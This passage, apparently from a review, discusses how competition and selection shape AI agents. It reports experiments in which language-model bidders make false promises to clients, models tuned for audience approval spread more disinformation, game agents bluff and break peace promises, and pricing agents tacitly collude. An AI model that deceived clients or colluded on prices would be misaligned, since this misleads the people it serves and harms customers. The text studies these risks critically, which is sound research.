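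The same habit can lead to plain mistakes in everyday decisions. Suppose a firm's profit is 100 in good conditions and 50 in bad ones, which are equally likely, and replacing its manager always adds 5. After trading, the board receives news about conditions and tends to replace the manager when the news is bad, so conditions are bad in 80% of the cases with a replacement and 20% of those without. The market then prices profit at 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 105 = 65 if the manager is replaced and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 if the manager is kept. These prices favor keeping the manager, even though replacing them would always increase profit by 5.

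Hanson calls this decision selection bias and regards it as a minor flaw. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* treats it as more serious, arguing that rational agents who follow causal decision theory cannot use such prices to make decisions. In the example, the bias depends on the board learning something that traders did not know. If the board flipped a fair coin instead, the prices would be 80 and 75, which would favor the replacement.

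### Randomising, and what it costs

Cancelled bets also give traders a reason to lie. Suppose a market pays traders for reducing the expected squared error of its prices. Plan A has an 80% chance of success and plan B has 70%, but the market prices them at 75% and 20%. If a trader who knows the true chances corrects both prices, the decision-maker chooses plan A, so the trader earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on plan A and the market cancels the bet on plan B. If the trader instead corrects the price of plan B but pushes plan A down to 69%, the decision-maker chooses plan B, the worse plan, and the trader earns 0.5² = 0.25, a hundred times as much.

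Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that randomising solves this problem. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the payments for the chosen action by that chance. If it picks the higher-priced plan 99% of the time, it multiplies payments for the other plan by 100 when it picks that one. The honest trader can then expect 0.0025 + 0.25 = 0.2525, whichever plan is the favourite. Pushing plan A down to 69% cuts this to about 0.2404.

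Chen and colleagues also proved that the decision-maker cannot avoid taking the risk, because every action must have some chance of being chosen, including any that would be disastrous. Making that chance smaller reduces the expected harm but increases the payments that someone has to fund.

Randomising can also mislead an agent when its environment responds to its probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which taking one box is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, where *p* is the agent's probability of taking one box, and taking both is worth *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75, and one that always takes both earns 0.25. But many learning methods that randomise aim to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. Regret here is *p*²/4, so always taking both boxes gives zero regret, while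 always taking one gives 0.25 despite earning more. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore do not require rational agents to randomise.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Most of these models assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome it predicts. But a published forecast of a bank run can cause one by frightening depositors. Suppose a forecast of 10% leads to a run 10% of the time, and a forecast of 99% leads to a run 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. Selecting forecasters for low error therefore favours the forecaster whose prediction causes the run.

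Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this problem through a company whose forecasting machine may be shaping the events it predicts. One worry in the story is that a machine whose parts compete like traders would reward parts that make their own predictions come true. In the bank example, a trader could buy shares in a run at 10 cents, spread alarm and sell them at 99 cents. The same bias can arise without any intent to harm, because if some traders happen to back self-fulfilling forecasts, they get richer and gain more influence over the price.

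Research on performative prediction, the study of forecasts that affect what they predict, offers a partial answer. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes a stable forecast, which is accurate once people have reacted to it, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error after they react. Suppose a forecast of *p* makes an event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The stable forecast is 40%. A forecaster that starts at 80% and always moves to the latest observed rate goes to 60%, 50%, 45% and so on towards 40%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way when forecasts affect the world weakly enough and the error measure is well behaved.

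A forecaster selected for its final score would instead forecast 0% in this example, because that minimises the expected squared error of 0.2 + 0.1*p*, even though the event then happens 20% of the time. Competition among whole forecasters can therefore favour a false forecast where ordinary retraining would reach an accurate one. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for events with two possible outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a stable one if the forecast's influence is limited. They also proved that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

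Even a stable forecast may be harmful, as the bank run shows. Stuart Armstrong has proposed hiding some forecasts at random and scoring only the hidden ones, so that a forecaster gains nothing by influencing its readers. The forecasts that people see are then estimates of what would happen if nobody had read them, and they may be wrong once people react.

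## Deception, spite and cooperation among competing agents

Selection copies agents that do better than their rivals, so an agent can get ahead by making its rivals do worse. In the replicator equation, a variant's share of the population grows only if its fitness is above average. An agent can therefore spread through what biologists call spite, an act that lowers its own fitness but hurts the others more.

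### Spite and the number of rivals

Suppose an act costs the actor 1 and costs one rival 3. In a population of *N*, the actor has *N* − 1 rivals, so the act lowers their average payoff by 3/(*N* − 1). Relative to that average, the actor's payoff changes by

*−1 + 3/(N − 1)*

| Population | Change in relative payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −0.97 |

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that selection can favour spite in small populations. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer extended this to evolutionarily stable strategies, showing that in a small population a strategy can be stable because it keeps its users ahead of everyone else, even if another strategy would earn them more. He later applied the argument to the theory that competition selects profit-maximising firms. If a large firm produces more than the profit-maximising amount, the price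 falls for everyone, and its rivals may lose more than it does. The firms that survive therefore need not be profit maximisers.

The formula assumes a single victim. If the act sets every rival back by 3, the actor gains 2 relative to each of them, however many there are. An agent that can slow down everyone else's work at little loss to itself therefore has an advantage even in a very large population.

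The relevant *N* is the number of agents competing for the same copies. An evolutionary algorithm that plays agents against each other in pairs and copies the winner sets *N* to 2, even if the population contains thousands. League training, which Google DeepMind used for its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, has agents play against a pool of current and past versions of one another. Winning depends only on relative performance, so harming the opponent is as good as helping oneself. That suits StarCraft, where the aim is to beat the opponent, but van-routing programs selected in the same way might learn to block each other's loading bays. Their designer could instead score each program on its own deliveries and compare it with many programs that work in other cities.

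### Deception in the Bidding Arena

A false promise can also win a contest without improving anything, because it only has to sound better than the rival's offer. Ying, Dai and colleagues studied this in *Evolving Deception* (2026) using the Bidding Arena, a set of 50 scenarios in which two language-model agents compete for a client's contract. In one scenario, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would take 21 days and charge at least $3,500, and a senior developer would take 10 days and charge at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, but the client knows only what the bidders tell it.

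After a session, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on the reasons, and rewrote its own instructions. An auditor with access to the bidders' true costs and schedules counted their false claims. These are the results when the prompts neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Turns with a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
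| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |

All six models won more often and lied more often after the revision, but the models that increased their lying the most did not gain the most wins. DeepSeek had the largest rise in falsehoods and the smallest rise in wins, so some of the extra wins may have come from other improvements in the pitches.

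Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which goes well beyond their evidence. Before the agents revised their instructions, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, so deception was present from the start. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and the experiment did not copy successful agents or remove failed ones. Showing that deception is stable would require an invasion test, in which researchers add a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and see whether the honest agents spread.

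The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The pre-revision figures are identical to those from a separate setting in which each bidder made a single pitch. With GPT-5 in that setting, the first bidder won 6% of contracts and the second won 4%, although the client was supposed to name a winner. When bidders debated over several rounds, their win rates added up to 100%, and GPT-5 won 16% to 18% as first bidder without any revision. Because a single pitch is one turn, the share of turns with a falsehood should also equal the share of sessions with one, but GPT-5's figures were 64% and 94%. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in format or scoring.

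GPT-4o served as both client and auditor. In a check of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and largely agreed about which turns were deceptive, so its judgment was probably not the main problem. The client's instructions matter more, because they told it to check whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. No bidder could honestly make that promise in a scenario like the online shop, and the client never found out whether the winner kept it.

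Agents advised to be honest could also win. In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, some agents received advice not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contract with this advice, while Kimi won 90% with advice to deceive. But the agents advised to be honest still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, according to the auditor, perhaps because their original prompts allowed deception. Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session. The test therefore does not show how a truthful bidder would do. Advice to deceive produced strategies that transferred better. Across nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract after that advice, compared with 67% after advice to be honest.

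### Training on what audiences prefer

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the message most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

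The second version gave these results:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

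El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which makes them sound more dramatic. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The social media pair, in which disinformation nearly tripled, comes from a single model and method.

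The simulated readers could not check a message. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A detail like this makes a pitch more attractive, and no customer in the experiment ever received the case. Falsehood may therefore have increased as a side effect of selection for vivid, specific writing. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

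Success and falsehood did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. With the first training method, Qwen's sales pitches became barely more successful, but misrepresentation still rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation in sales rose again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of the readers' preferences from the effect of further training.

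### What agents do before any selection

Selection works on the tendencies a model already has. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) observed these tendencies in a game without learning or selection. Twenty agents built on GPT-5 mini managed industry, armed forces and a shared environment for up to 40 turns. They could attack their neighbours, and in some versions they announced whom, if anyone, they would attack next.

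Even when the prompts did not permit lying, 44% of the announcements were false, and the figure rose to 65% when the prompts permitted it. Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission to lie raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. At most about 2% of announcements were promises of peace that the agent broke by attacking.

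Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch between an announcement and the next turn's action as a lie. This would include an agent calling off an attack because its target had rearmed, so the 44% figure probably overstates deliberate deception. Still, an agent that relied on these announcements would often have been wrong.

How quickly selection can spread a trait depends partly on how common the trait is at the start. If liars leave 10% more copies than honest agents each generation, they need 49 generations to grow from 1% of the population to a majority, but only three if they start at 44%. A designer who finds deception after a few rounds of competition should therefore check how common it was before the first round.

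### Cooperation over generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested cooperation with a demanding donor game, in which gifts doubled in value and the richer half of the 12 agents survived. A gift of 1 takes 1 from the donor and raises the average payoff of the other 11 agents by 2/11, so the donor's payoff relative to that average drops by about 1.18. Generous agents can therefore survive only if others are more generous to them. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay its donor. But donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and could trace the chain of earlier gifts back up to three rounds.

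Populations built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need to start above a threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then collapsed.

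The strategies changed along with the outcomes. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation opened with a gift of 62%, based later gifts on past giving, and gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24%. A GPT-4o strategy from the same generation opened with 6%. When donors could see only one round back, cooperation grew less with Claude and did not emerge with Gemini.

Mutation bias may explain part of this, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The agents also knew the rules of survival and could plan for them, unlike the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market.

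Newer models also tend to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. In populations of 12 agents, the simulation repeatedly copied one agent, favouring high earners, and removed another, until only one type remained.

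When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral type did in the other two. The cooperative type's highest win rate was 70% of runs, with GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The payoffs from GPT-5.4 Mini's standard prompt show why cooperation won. Two cooperative strategies earned 3 points each per round, while two aggressive ones earned about 1 each. When a cooperative strategy met an aggressive one, it almost always defected, so the aggressive strategy averaged 1.079 points per round and the cooperative one 1.074. The aggressive strategy would narrowly win a contest decided by single matches, but it does much worse when selection depends on total points.

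Cooperation's advantage is fragile. When 10% of moves were flipped at random and two-thirds of the population started out aggressive, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would lead to 67%, so cooperation had lost most or all of its advantage. For all four models, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its strategies also narrowed the gap between cooperative and aggressive payoffs.

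Large anonymous groups gave much worse results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and directed it to serve either themselves or the group. Users tended to copy others who earned more. Agents saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. In one of the three games, each agent could keep 1 unit or contribute it, and the game doubled all contributions and split them equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 of its own unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

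| Game | Users serving the group, groups of 4 and 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 40% and 11% | 65% and 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% and 9% | 57% and 23% |
| Using a shared resource | 56% and 19% | 91% and 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them happened to contain mostly cooperative agents and earned more than the other groups. Within a group, an agent that keeps its unit always earns 1 more than an agent that contributes, so contributors can gain only from comparisons between groups.

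Small numbers encourage spite in the earlier example but help cooperation here, because the two cases differ in which agents compete with each other to be copied. The agents in Willis and colleagues' simulation played in groups of four, but their users compared earnings across the whole population of 512. If users had copied only the top earner in their own group, free riders would have had the advantage at every group size. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore have agents work in small groups but select them from a much larger pool.

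### When selection favours cooperation

Current models have little incentive to cooperate unless something rewards them for it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

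Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and *δ* is the chance of another round. Continuing to cooperate is worth 2/(1 − *δ*), while defecting now is worth 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperation is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more. The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. They also need to keep meeting the same partner. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied.

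Reputation can replace repeated meetings. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a donation game in which the same two agents never met twice and each agent alternated between giving and receiving. A donor pays *c* now and hopes to receive *b* in the next round, which is worth *γb* today if *γ* is the weight it puts on the next round. Cooperation can therefore last only if

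*γ ≥ c/b*

If a donor gives up 1 unit to give a recipient 2, cooperation requires agents to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Future partners must also hear about defections. The four reasoning models never cooperated when recipients could not tell others how a donor had behaved, but they cooperated 69% to 100% of the time when recipients could post public comments about donors. Universal defection remains an equilibrium even with such gossip, so these conditions make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

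Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluding pair because they checked reports against their own experience. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, a public record of how truthful agents had been to their neighbours left the overall rate of false announcements about the same, but made broken promises of peace rarer.

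A reputation system also has to judge refusals correctly. Vallinder and Hughes describe agents that help everyone, including known defectors. While everyone cooperates, these agents do as well as those that refuse to help defectors, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Stable norms avoid this by treating a refusal to help a defector as good behaviour, which requires knowing whom the agent refused.

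Partner choice lets cooperative agents leave those that exploit them, but this keeps exploiters from spreading only if they lose enough while finding new partners. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each per round, while a cheat earns 5 and then loses its partner. If the cheat can find a new victim immediately, it earns 5 every round and spreads. If it spends a round alone after each cheat, earning nothing, it averages 2.5 and does worse than the cooperators. A bad reputation lengthens the search. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents helped a persistent defector less and less as reports about it accumulated.

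Punishment can deter defectors, but the punisher also loses resources. Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend 1 unit to destroy 2 of the recipient's. With 12 agents, this lowers the punisher's payoff by about 0.82 units relative to the average of the other agents, so agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others have an advantage. Selection can more easily sustain refusing to help defectors, because the donor loses nothing by refusing. The option to punish appeared to raise the average wealth of Claude populations, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini populations used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

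Designers can also change the payoffs directly. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require a lone defector to pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. A trusted mediator can achieve a similar result. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Contracts and mediators were the most effective of the four mechanisms Tewolde and colleagues compared. When they simulated selection for individual payoff with the mechanisms in place, cooperation became more common.

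The Bidding Arena lacked all these safeguards. The client hired a bidder once, had no record of its past work, and could not penalise a broken promise. A natural next experiment would be to add a public record of finished contracts. But cooperation among agents can harm others, since repeated contact and the threat of punishment can also help sellers keep their prices high.

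## Price collusion and other outcomes in marketplaces of AI agents

A market can harm its customers even if every agent works faithfully for its owner. Suppose two online shops each use a program to set prices. The programs never communicate, but each keeps its price high because a price cut would prompt the other to cut too. Economists call this tacit collusion. An inspector who examined only one of the programs would just see it trying to make a profit. Competition law does little here because it mainly targets explicit agreements. Cartels inside a single system should be easier to deal with, because one designer controls the payment rules.

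### How learning programs come to charge high prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulated markets that simple programs can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and customers can buy from either firm or from neither. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 22 per period at the competitive price of 1.47, the one-period Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if two separate firms charged 1.92, either could cut its price to 1.65 and earn about 41 in that period, leaving its rival with about 20.

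Each firm set its price by Q-learning. A program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, so it kept 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of future reward. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried a random one, less and less often as time went on. After each period it updated the estimate for the price it had chosen:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)*

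The learning rate *α* was 0.15, and the weight on the next period, *δ*, was 0.95. The programs started with no information about demand and were not designed to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

*Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)*

where *π̄* is the average profit per firm after learning, *π_N* the competitive profit and *π_M* the monopoly profit. A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. If each firm in the example earned 28, the gain would be about 50%. The programs averaged 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration.

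High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore made collusion impossible or unattractive and checked whether prices fell. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, made only modest gains. When *δ* was 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the gain dropped to 16%. Most of that remaining gain could be because the 15 prices the programs could choose from did not include the competitive price.

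They also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both firms were charging 1.78, and the other program responded by lowering its price by about 13%, to 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. During that response, the program that had made the cut also charged a low price, slightly above its rival's. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the cheating firm's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell even further before recovering, which makes sense as a punishment but not as a simple drift back to the old prices.

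### Objections to the simulations

The programs learned slowly. With medium settings, a pair needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But most of what a program learned applied only to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that could still mean months in a real market.

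Collusion also weakens as the number of sellers grows. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and it fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. These profits are still far above the competitive level, but little can be inferred from them about a market with dozens of sellers.

The competing programs were also of the same type, which may make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues left competition between different types of program to later research. Differences between the firms mattered less. The gain was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's.

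*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions as a further obstacle that competitors may be able to exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found little room for such exploitation once the programs had finished learning, because each program's strategy was then close to the best reply to the other's. They did not test whether a competitor could exploit a program that was still learning.

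### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent had a record of the last 100 periods and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

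The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In the "profit" version, they told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting" version, they encouraged agents to try risky or aggressive options and pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but the profit version led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level.

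Fish and colleagues later added an instruction to prefer early profits, and in February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Calvano and colleagues' measure gives the following profit gains for the last 50 periods:

| Case | Average price | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
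| GPT-4, undercutting wording, early profits preferred | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

In theory, a preference for early profits should weaken collusion, because it makes later punishment less important. Here, telling the agents to prefer early profits made almost no difference. They even mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans, perhaps because the instruction mentioned the future. A regulator who tried to prevent collusion by prescribing the wording of prompts could therefore get surprising results.

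Fish and colleagues tested whether reasoning about price wars affects prices by going back to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone cannot explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

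The evidence that language models punish price cuts is weaker than it is for Q-learning. With the profit wording, a rival's price cut of 0.10 predicted that the model would cut its own price by only about 0.01 in the next period, and with the undercutting wording by about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But an ordinary competitor would also lower its price somewhat when its rival does, so forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

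When one firm used the profit wording and the other used the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price. This partly answers the objection about identical algorithms, although both firms used GPT-4. The agent with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more than its opponent. If a designer copied the higher earner in each pair, the undercutting wording would spread and prices would probably fall. If the designer instead copied the top earners across many separate markets, the profit wording could spread, as long as agents that used it often met each other.

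Prompt wording had a similar effect in repeated auctions between two bidders who valued an item equally. Agents told in their prompts that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

### Collusion from optimised prompts

A small change in wording can raise prices, so a procedure that rewrites prompts to increase profit might find such changes by itself. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with two GPT-5.2 agents that competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. A language model then studied the records and rewrote a page of advice for both agents, three times in all. Tian barred specific prices and secret messages from the advice.

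The evolved advice was for agents to consider their price relative to the competitor's, follow when the competitor's price drifted upward, and avoid charging exactly the same. Prices became steadier, and each firm's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (*p* = 0.03). The same behaviour appeared in four markets not used in the optimisation. But the firms' total profit did not rise significantly. The agents had already charged more than the competitive price before optimisation, so the new prompts mainly stabilised the high prices and divided the profit more evenly.

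The set-up also favoured coordination. Both competitors received the same advice, which was optimised to increase their combined profit, as a cartel would do. Real competitors would each optimise their own prompt for their own profit, and might learn to undercut each other. Some of the final advice did encourage undercutting, since it recommended charging clearly less than the market leader, which two firms cannot both do. Tian counted any pricing above the competitive level as collusion and did not test whether the agents would punish a price cut.

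### Evidence from real markets

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jonathan Adams and others, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups also grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain the faster growth in markups, but so could better estimates of what customers will pay, or successful firms may tend to adopt AI first. The evidence for collusion would be stronger if prices rose only where all the competitors had adopted such tools.

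Delta, Virgin Atlantic and other airlines have started to use generative AI for pricing, and so has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. This makes the question of collusion more urgent, but adoption alone isn't evidence of collusion. In 2026 the company Andon Labs published an experiment in which language models could exchange messages and used them to collude. The pricing experiments didn't allow such messages, so they may understate the risk of collusion.

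Firms cannot find out whether a model will collude just by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not help sellers collude. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they cannot do with human managers.

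### Buyers that take the first offer

Agents that buy can distort a market too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace, built mainly at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. An assistant searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. At the start, it doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget. The experiments used invented customers and businesses, including Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

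With ideal search results, the leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. For example, if an assistant receives three offers and is ten times as likely to accept the first as either of the others, the fastest business wins 83% of the orders, regardless of quality.

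If businesses copied the service agents that won the most orders, selection would favour fast replies. Quality could fall as a correlated response, because checking the stock or tailoring an offer takes time. This pressure would come from the buyers' own bias, whereas the pressure to write less in the arithmetic market came from a payment rule that the experimenters chose. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then shuffling them, but an assistant that favours whichever offer comes first would still choose badly.

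Bansal and colleagues also found that the agents were vulnerable to manipulation. A seller may therefore profit by manipulating the buyer's agent instead of improving its own offer, much like the deceptive bidders in the Bidding Arena.

### Competition for jobs

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, studied a simulated labour market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve one of its skills. Clients cannot observe skill, but they see the agent's reputation for each type of task. The platform ranks bids by

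*score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4*

plus some random variation. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid 35% below the client's budget to match one that has a reputation of 0.8 and bids the full budget.

In a comparison of eight language models, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2%, although its winning bids averaged 74% of the budget. Llama 4 Maverick won 3.7%, less than either of two simple fixed strategies.

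Agents that did well tended to judge their own competitiveness accurately, work out what their rivals were doing, and plan over many rounds. To test whether these habits caused the success, Chiu and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked for all three. GPT-5 agents with this prompt won 14.3% of the market on average, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 agents that only had to reason step by step. The researchers then tried every combination of the three parts:

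| Part of the prompt | Market share without it | Market share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one's own competitiveness | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Watching rivals and demand | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Planning ahead | 11.1% | 13.9% |

The prompt still helped without its hints about the market, but less. An agent gains market share by taking it from rivals, so these results don't show that clients got better work.

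When the platform published the winning prices, agents undercut each other, and average winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget. Agents also tended to train less, though this depended on how the reputation system worked. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee encouraged training and raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale.

Published prices lowered pay in AI-Work, but in Calvano and colleagues' market, visible prices let sellers punish price cuts and keep prices high. The number of competitors may explain the difference. Calvano and colleagues' market had the same two firms competing every period, while AI-Work typically had ten or more agents bidding for a changing list of jobs. An experiment that varied only the number of bidders could test this.

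AI labour markets may also be unusually concentrated, because one agent can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal amounts and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, which let agents build reputations in different specialities. The 100 agents in these runs acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than the agents' strategies. Job markets for AI agents such as BountyBook and ClawGig were online in 2026, but Chiu and colleagues did not study their wages or concentration.

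### Proposed rules for markets of agents

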